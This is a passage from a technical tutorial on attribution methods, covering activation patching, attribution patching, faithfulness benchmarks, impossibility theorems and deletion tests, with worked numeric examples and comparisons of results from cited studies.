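Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the text until the cue is gone. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied this mainly to classifiers that read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, negation words are more common in contradictions. A classifier can therefore do well by reacting to "never" without comparing the sentences. Their method has four main steps:

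1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests for the pattern in any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Ten of 625 candidates survived this step and the removal of near-duplicates.
3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
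4. The classifier scores both versions. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The fall in step 4 is a removal contrast on the probability scale, with the rewritten text as the anchor. The method confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of the cues, with the average falls for BERT:

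| Cue | Label | Odds ratio in the data | Fall in points | Text pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
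| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue goes with its label in the training data, where 1 means no association. It is a poor guide to what the classifiers use, since RoBERTa hardly responded to three cues that BERT relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the cue in the last row, but its average fall for BERT is close to that for negation. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it does not settle the question.

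In one of their text pairs, a single rewrite changes several cues at once. The premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite drops "all" twice from the premise and changes the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". The code counts four cues as removed, including negation in the hypothesis. The rewritten hypothesis still contains a negation, "cannot", but the code doesn't detect it because its word list omits that word.

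When several cues occur together, the score is therefore a block contrast. Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper limit on each cue's own effect, which holds only if the cues don't offset or mask one another. They also removed cues one at a time on a collection of online comments. All ten cues had passed the joint test for BERT, but interjections failed the one-at-a-time test.

Part of a fall could also come from the rewording itself. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label. Rewriting film reviews to remove words such as "stupid" or "superb" changed the probability by less than one point on average, which also suggests that rewording alone has little effect. The paper concludes that the classifier doesn't exploit these words as shortcuts. The classifier may still use them, since the rewritten review had to express the same opinion, and a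 long review usually expresses it more than once.

### Two prompts and two answer tokens

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for each one. The input and the anchor become two prompts, and the output is usually the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. This difference is a margin, so it cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to name a city.

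Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose that a model gives these logits:

| Prompt | Rome | Paris | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| The Louvre is in | 8 | 9 | −1 |

Changing the landmark lowers the difference between the Rome and Paris logits by 6.5. The odds between the two go from about 245 to 1 for Rome to about 2.7 to 1 for Paris. The fall in Rome's logit accounts for 4 of the 6.5, and the rise in Paris's logit accounts for the other 2.5.

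Checking the two logits separately helps catch a false result that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Suppose a change damages the model so badly that Rome and Paris get the same logit on the Louvre prompt. The logit difference then rises from −1 to 0, which looks like partial progress towards "Rome", although the model has only lost its preference for Paris.

The second prompt also determines what the comparison can detect. Replacing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark. Replacing "city" with "country" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes which fact the model has to supply. None of these comparisons can reveal the parts of the model that respond the same way to both prompts.

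Some behaviours have no obvious pair of answer tokens. One is anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks that its metric follows the behaviour before using that metric to look for the parts of the model involved.

### Patching one activation

Between the prompt and the logits, a language model computes many intermediate values, called activations. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. Changing one word of the prompt can change the activations at that position and at every later one. To find out which of them carry the effect, researchers swap activations instead of words, a technique known as activation patching:

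1. Run the model on the anchor prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the input prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Run it on the input prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the one in step 2.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies occlusion and activation patching as the same technique applied to different parts of the system. The arithmetic in the running example is the same for both. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are now three activations in one layer, each equal to 1 on the Colosseum prompt and 0 on the Louvre prompt, and the formula gives the logit difference between Rome and Paris. That difference is 5.5 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on the Louvre prompt, as in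 the table.

Copying the Louvre value of x₁ into the Colosseum run lowers the difference from 5.5 to 0.5, so the removal contrast is 5. Copying the Colosseum value into the Louvre run raises the difference from −1 to 1, so the insertion contrast is 2. Researchers call the first direction noising and the second denoising. As with input features, noising can miss redundant activations, and denoising can miss activations that only have an effect together.

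Unlike input features, activations are computed in order, and later ones can depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring only the neuron brings the answer back, because its saved value already contains the result of the earlier stage, but restoring only the head doesn't. Denoising alone would therefore find the neuron and miss the head, while noising finds both.

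Patching an early activation also changes whatever later layers compute from it, so the resulting change in the logit measures the activation's total effect. Researchers isolate a direct connection between two components with path patching, which lets the new value reach only one chosen component.

Redundancy can also develop during the experiment. In some models, disabling an attention head causes a backup head to compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups restored about 70 percent of it. A head that normally adds 2 to a logit would then have a removal contrast of about 0.6.

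*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a similar effect inside a single attention head. The head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so reducing the attention to one token increases the attention to the others. If the other tokens carry the same information, the output hardly changes.

### An early experiment on factual recall

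*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested how much the choice of output affects the result. In the experiment, GPT-2 XL completed factual statements about a subject, as in the Colosseum prompt, while the MLPs were patched in groups of five neighbouring layers at each token position. Earlier work had suggested that the last token of the subject was especially important.

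The experiment measured how far the last subject token stood out as a ratio. When the anchor prompt contained a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 for probability but only 1.22 for the logit difference. When random noise was added to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would have seen a much more sharply localised effect than one who looked at the logit difference.

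The experiment is evidence that the scale matters, but not that the results on either scale show where the model stores the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda also report that noise can be an unreliable reference, since with slightly less of it the model may still give the correct answer. They trust the logit difference most but recommend computing several outputs.

### The gradient shortcut, called attribution patching

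Patching every connection in a language model can take thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025). It is the gradient shortcut from the previous section, applied to activations:

estimated change = slope of the output × (anchor's value − input's value)

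For x₁ in the running example, this is 8 × (0 − 1) = −8, whereas the true change is −5. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reduce the error by also measuring how fast the slope changes:

corrected change = estimated change + ½ × curvature × (anchor's value − input's value)²

The curvature for x₁ is 6x₂, which is 6 at the input, so the correction adds 3 and gives −5. This result is exact here because the formula has no power of x₁ above the square. A real activation is a list of numbers, so the curvature becomes a matrix, but one more gradient calculation gives the required term.

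In language models, a single correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the swap into five smaller steps and correct each one. They compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of the true effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
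|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

The correction works well for two of the name tasks but leaves most of the error in factual recall uncorrected. Integrated gradients with ten steps did no better there, with an error of 40.6 percent. Either method should match exact patching with enough steps, but the two agree closely with each other and not with exact patching, which suggests that a few more steps wouldn't solve the problem.

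These errors can hide an important component. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with the shortcut and correcting only those where the curvature term is large relative to the estimate. For x₁ this ratio is 3/8, just above their recommended threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The threshold is therefore better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their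 estimates to adjust the others.

### How the methods compare on a benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests a whole set of scores together. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, replaces all the others with their values from the anchor prompt, and calculates how much of the logit difference survives:

faithfulness = (kept connections − all replaced) / (full model − all replaced)

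Each term stands for the logit difference in that condition. Keeping x₁ and x₂ in the running example gives (5 + 1)/(5.5 + 1), or about 0.92. The benchmark repeats this for sets of different sizes and measures the average distance from 1, so lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Method | GPT-2, choosing a name | Qwen-2.5, choosing a name | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
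| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with slopes averaged between the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did much worse on Qwen-2.5 than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching took so long that they ran it on fewer examples, and a score for one connection may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason applies equally to attribution patching, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

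The choice of reference value also affected the results. Computing the attribution patching scores with average activations instead of those from the second prompt worsened the GPT-2 result from 0.03 to 0.29. But the test replaces connections with values from the second prompt, so it favours scores computed the same way.

A method can do well on this benchmark and still estimate the effect of a single swap poorly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces GIM, which adjusts the gradients to approximate changing several attention scores at once, and reports the best results to date on this part of the benchmark. But Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching at estimating the effect of single components on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because GIM is designed to capture joint effects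 that a single swap leaves out.

### What does the activation stand for?

Input features have known meanings. A column called "income" contains income, and anyone can read the word that changed between two sentences. An activation is a list of numbers, and one list may encode the language of the prompt, the landmark and the type of statement together. A large contrast shows that the output depends on something that differs between the two saved values, but not what that difference represents.

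Probing trains a second, simple model to read a property, such as the landmark, from the activation. This also doesn't show whether the original model uses that property. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that probing detects a correlation.

A stronger test is to predict what patching will do. Suppose we think part of an activation records whether to carry a one when adding. If we copy that part from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25, which needs one, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

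Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B to see whether it adds by carrying. The best method, distributed alignment search, trains on examples to find the directions in the activation that behave as the hypothesis predicts. With this method, the model gave the predicted answer 65 percent of the time at the best layer. Selecting individual neurons reached 58 percent, and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, reached 55 percent. Either the model doesn't add by carrying in this way, or none of the methods fully isolated the carry.

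*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching a chosen direction in an activation can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. The answer can therefore change as predicted even when the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction to produce it.

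## How well the scores hold up in tests

In the running example, the removal contrast of 5 for x₁ is the difference between two runs of the model. Repeating those runs gives the same difference, so the score is correct by construction as a report of that swap. But people often use scores to predict what would happen in other runs. They may take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the logit, or a score near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. They may also expect that replacing the top three features together would change the output most. These predictions can be wrong, and most research on the reliability of attributions tests predictions like them.

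### The same score for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a user who has only the scores for one input and must use them to predict how the output would change if a single feature moved slightly from its current value. The user chooses between two possible answers, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls".

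They measure success by two rates. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Each rate is for the least favourable model that fits the answer. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and any other way of guessing without looking at the scores also gives a total of 1. The main theorem is that the scores can't improve on this:

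specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means only that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The feature must also be continuous, and some of the anchor's values for it must lie outside the short interval the user is asking about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and to follow straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size usually can.

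A small change to the running example shows how the scores can fail. Feature x₃ contributes 0.5x₃ to the logit. Replace this term with

4.5x₃ − 4x₃²

In both models, the x₃ term contributes 0 at the reference value, x₃ = 0, and 0.5 at the input, x₃ = 1, so baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give x₃ a score of 0.5. Someone who knew only these scores couldn't tell whether raising x₃ from 1 to 1.1 would raise the logit by 0.05, as it does in the original model, or lower it by 0.39, as it does in the new one.

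A score of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the logit. If x₃ contributed 4x₃ − 4x₃², swapping between 0 and 1 would give it a score of zero, but setting it to 0.5 would raise the logit by 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

The general proof works the same way. In an additive model, completeness and linearity fix a feature's score as the value of its function at the input minus the function's average over the reference values. The user wants to know the function's shape near the input, but changing the function elsewhere can produce any score without altering that shape.

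The plain gradient avoids this problem over a short enough interval, but it can fail over a longer one. In the altered model, the slope for x₃ at the input is −3.5, which correctly indicates that a small increase lowers the logit.

### Worst cases and average cases

The theorem concerns the worst-case models in a flexible family, so it doesn't show that scores are uninformative for a typical trained network. To check whether failures are also common, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple family of one-feature models with output axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time, provided that the average of xⁿ over the anchors is between 0.5 and 1.

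Their proof also assumes that the anchors average zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. This assumption greatly affects how often the signs disagree. With n = 2 and two equally weighted anchors at −0.8 and 0.8, they disagree for about 31 percent of models. With a single anchor at 0.9, which also meets the stated condition, they disagree for only about 1 percent, because the anchor is so close to the input that the score is nearly a slope multiplied by a short distance.

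They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of them tables and three of them collections of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. To find out how a network really responded to a feature, they made 20 copies of the case and shifted that feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tested whether the scores could predict the answers to two questions:

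- Is the output higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- Does changing the feature make the output vary unusually much?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

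The first question put methods with an anchor at a disadvantage. The test treated a high score as evidence that the output rises with the feature, but the score's sign also depends on whether the input is above or below the anchor. If a model outputs 2x, an input of −1 and an anchor of 0 give a score of −2, even though raising x raises the output. This may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the anchor than with its mean, since inputs are rarely below the minimum. Dividing the score by xᵢ − aᵢ would correct the sign. The experiments therefore probably make the scores look less informative about direction than they are, but this doesn't affect the theorem, which holds even if the user knows both the input and the anchor.

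### Does a single swap escape the theorems?

Removal and insertion contrasts aren't complete, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues don't test them as attribution methods either. They replace one feature as part of defining the behaviour that the user wants to infer.

The proof still applies to single swaps, because the models it constructs are additive. In an additive model, both contrasts equal the score that any complete and linear method would give, so they fail to distinguish the same pairs of models. In the running example, x₃'s removal and insertion contrasts are both 0.5 before and after the model is altered. A single swap is no better than a Shapley value at showing what happens between the anchor and the input, or just beyond the input.

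The swap has an advantage when the user wants to know what would happen at the reference value itself. With a reference value of 0, it gives the exact change in the logit if x₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the other features stay the same, which the Shapley and integrated gradients scores do not. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires a reference value outside the interval of interest.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For the altered model, one more swap shows that the logit does not rise steadily with x₃. Setting x₃ to 0.5 gives a logit of 6.25, which is higher than both the 5 at x₃ = 0 and the 5.5 at x₃ = 1.

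They also calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature matters at all within an interval of length δ. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature and that the smallest change worth detecting is ε. If the user tries n random values, the sensitivity by their formula is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 percent. For ten features that can change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the same task takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The calculation also requires a limit on how steep the model can be, which few users of a large network know. Direct queries are therefore most practical for specific questions about one or two features.

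### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers who compare attribution methods on images usually test whether the scores put the pixels in a useful order. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a chosen value and record the output.
3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Average the outputs over all the steps.

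A lower average is better, because it means the output fell early. The insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better.

Both tests change many features together, so they don't check whether a single-swap score is correct. Take the logit max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, with an input of ones and an anchor of zeros. The removal contrasts are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the Shapley scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. These are the results of the deletion test, with ties resolved in numerical order:

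| Ranking | Order of deletion | Logit at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal contrasts | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley scores | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.80 |

The removal contrasts correctly predict the first step: replacing x₃ lowers the logit by 0.4, while replacing x₁ would have left it unchanged. The Shapley ranking still does better on this test because it places both redundant features ahead of x₃. It also does better on the insertion test, 0.85 to 0.80.

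In an additive model, each step of the deletion test lowers the logit by exactly that feature's removal contrast, computed with the test's replacement value as the reference value. Ranking features by those contrasts therefore gives the best possible result. This makes the test a poor way to compare reference values, as seen with blurred images.

### How the replacement value decides the winner

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-scoring method can change with the replacement value, even when the model is linear. If the deletion test replaces pixels with zero, the best methods are occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and RISE, which scores pixels by hiding many random parts of the image. If the test perturbs pixels with uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy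 copies of the input.

The reason is easiest to see with two features. Let the logit be 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5), which gives a logit of 8. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the logit by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so a ranking by swaps puts x₂ first. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it puts x₁ first. Now run the deletion test twice, once replacing each feature with zero and once subtracting noise that averages 0.5:

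| Ranking | Replace with zero | Average | Subtract noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with zero, x₂ first | 8, 3, 0 | 3.67 | 8, 7.5, 6 | 7.17 |
| Gradient, x₁ first | 8, 5, 0 | 4.33 | 8, 6.5, 6 | 6.83 |

Each ranking wins once. Replacing a feature with zero changes the logit by the coefficient times the feature's value, whereas noise changes it by the coefficient times the noise, so the original value no longer matters. (Picard and colleagues state their result for noise added to the feature. That would raise the logit in this example, but the size of the change would still depend only on the coefficient and the noise.)

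The same instability appeared in ResNet-50, in tests of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The replacements included random noise, single fixed values, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and images that kept only some of the original frequencies. The ranking of methods under the deletion test changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable one.

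The insertion test ranked the methods much more consistently than the deletion test did across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, so it seemed more reliable. Picard and colleagues then measured how unusual the images were at each step by the distance from each image's internal representation in the network to its nearest neighbour. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's normal range, while about 80 percent of the deletion score came from images within it.

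Their explanation is that the insertion test starts with a very strange image and gives the highest score to the method that makes it look normal in the fewest steps. A method can do this well whatever the replacement is, so a stable ranking doesn't prove that the test measures what the network relies on. The deletion test uses more realistic images but ranks the methods less consistently, and neither test can settle which method is best.

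None of the usual replacement values both removed the information in the image and kept the image within the normal range. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when they filled the entire image. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that brings the network's second-to-last layer as close as possible to zero. This improved the trade-off, but it means each network has its own replacement image.

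### Molecules with a known answer

Another way to test a method is to use a model whose reasoning is already known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph neural networks that take a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The researchers set all the main networks' weights by hand, so they know which atoms the answer should depend on. They found no classification errors in tests on millions of molecules.

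They measured how often an explanation ranks an atom in the motif above an atom outside it. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is what random scores would get. For each motif, they tested two versions of the network's final step. One passes on the largest signal from any atom, and the other turns the signals into an output of 0 or 1. These are the average results for five of the seven methods:

| Method | Largest signal | Output of 0 or 1 |
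|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX, which searches for an important group of atoms | 0.899 | 0.894 |

The two gradient methods do no better than guessing on the second version of the network because its output is flat around the input. Both versions detect the same motif, so whether a gradient method works can depend on a detail of the network that doesn't affect its classifications.

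Sampled Shapley values rarely ranked atoms badly, but they were often slightly wrong. For the motif that needed the largest network, they ranked every atom correctly in only 3 of 22 molecules, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. More samples improved the results, so at least part of the error came from the sampling.

Matuszek and colleagues didn't test single swaps, but most of the result for an output of 0 or 1 follows from the networks' design. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom. If the molecule contains one copy of the motif, removing any of the motif's atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other atom changes nothing, so the removal contrasts rank the atoms perfectly. If there are two separate copies, removing an atom from one leaves the other intact, so every removal contrast is zero. Insertion fails in both cases because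 a single atom can't form a motif that requires several.

### Where integrated gradients went wrong

Integrated gradients made its most frequent errors on a motif with a nitrogen atom at one end. In one molecule, it gave a carbon atom outside the motif a higher score than some atoms inside it. The network has separate units for nitrogen atoms with three and four carbon neighbours, and this nitrogen had four. Along the path from the anchor to the input, all features are a fraction α of their final values, and the unit for four neighbours receives

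4α³ − 3

It responds only when this is positive, which requires α above about 0.91. Just above that value, a slight change in the extra carbon can affect the final output, so integrated gradients gives the carbon credit. Removing the carbon from the real molecule leaves the output at 1, so its removal contrast is correctly zero. The error arises because integrated gradients runs the network on fractions of atoms.

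Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a network that makes integrated gradients give wrong explanations. Its motif is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The original network had one main layer, and integrated gradients gave perfect explanations for all 9,999 test molecules. The new network passes redundant signals between neighbouring atoms through six layers before reaching the same decision. Integrated gradients' average score fell only to 0.97, but just 7.6 percent of its explanations were perfect.

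The two networks follow the same rule when every atom is either fully present or absent, so removing one atom at a time should give the same scores for both. Integrated gradients can give different scores because the networks differ when atoms are partially present. The method's implementation invariance guarantees identical scores only for networks that agree on every input.

Single swaps would have trouble with another hand-built network, which has a more conventional design and detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and an oxygen atom double-bonded to carbon. The network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, so replacing an oxygen atom with the all-zero anchor changes nothing. On this network, sampled Shapley values averaged 0.65, integrated gradients 0.71 and the plain gradient 0.79. The plain gradient was the only method that produced any perfect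 explanations, and it did so for 3 of 9,999 molecules.

Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using the benchmark mainly to rank methods. A hand-built network can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is in trained networks.

### How far can methods disagree?

Different attribution methods can give almost unrelated scores for the same prediction. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour and often serve as a simple stand-in for the weather. They trained a network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, and its forecasts accounted for 99.99 percent of the variance in the test data. The network predicts numbers rather than classes, but the attribution methods work in the same way.

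Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate reference explanations without the network. In the formulas for three kinds of attribution, they replaced the network's gradients with the true rates of change from the equations. They compared seven attribution methods with these references and with one another at 500 points, for every pair of input and output variables.

The methods fell into three groups. The plain gradient was the only method in the first. The second contained the gradient times the input and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network according to how much each unit contributed. The third contained integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, both with the average state as the baseline. Each group also included the physical reference built to match it.

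Scores from the plain gradient's group had correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 with scores from the group containing the gradient times the input. The correlation rose to at most 0.35 when Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. The groups disagreed most about whether a variable pushed the forecast up or down. This disagreement is less concerning because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures how the forecast responds to a small change in the variable, while multiplying it by the input estimates how much the variable contributes relative to zero. If the variable is negative, the two scores have opposite signs even in a linear model.

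Methods that supposedly work alike can also give different scores. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with two versions of relevance propagation, but only 0.68 with a version that discards negative contributions in one layer. Agreement between methods doesn't prove their scores are good either. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave similar scores here partly because they used the same reference value, so a badly chosen one would have distorted both.

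Unlike the hand-built molecular networks, the physical references also test what the network has learned. If an attribution differs from its reference, the method may be at fault, or the network may have learned the wrong relationship. Higgs and colleagues found that the network's explanations could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were most accurate. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model's attributions describe how the real system works.

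The version that analysts rated clearest in the 2026 audit of Shapley methods also tends to create impossible inputs, so people's preferences can't settle the disagreement.

### What to report with a score

Since different choices produce different correct scores, a reader needs to know which choices were made. The score of x₁ in the running example shows how much each one can matter:

| What to report | Effect on the score of x₁ |
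|---|---|
| Class and output | 5 for the logit of c, but 1 for the margin over class d |
| Anchor | 5 if the anchor's value is 0, but 3.25 if it is 0.5 |
| Direction of the swap | 5 for removal, but 2 for insertion |
| Grouping | 5 alone, but 6 for the block of x₁ and x₂ |
| Number of anchors | 5 with one anchor at 0, but an average of 2.5 if half the anchors are at 0 and half at 1 |

Unless marked otherwise in the table, the scores are removal contrasts in the logit of c with an anchor of zeros. Analysts who report an average should also give the range or spread. If they took the anchors from a particular group, such as applicants who only just passed, they should explain how they selected them.

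It also helps to publish every class's logit for the original input, the reference input and each swapped input, so that readers can calculate the other outputs themselves. Noting whether the swapped inputs could occur in practice helps readers judge how far to trust the model's response to them.

An analyst can report most of a swap's result in one sentence, such as "Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 while holding the other features fixed lowered the margin of class c over class d from 0.5 to −0.5." If the analyst also claims that smaller changes in x₁ would lower the margin, the report should include runs at some values between 0 and 1.
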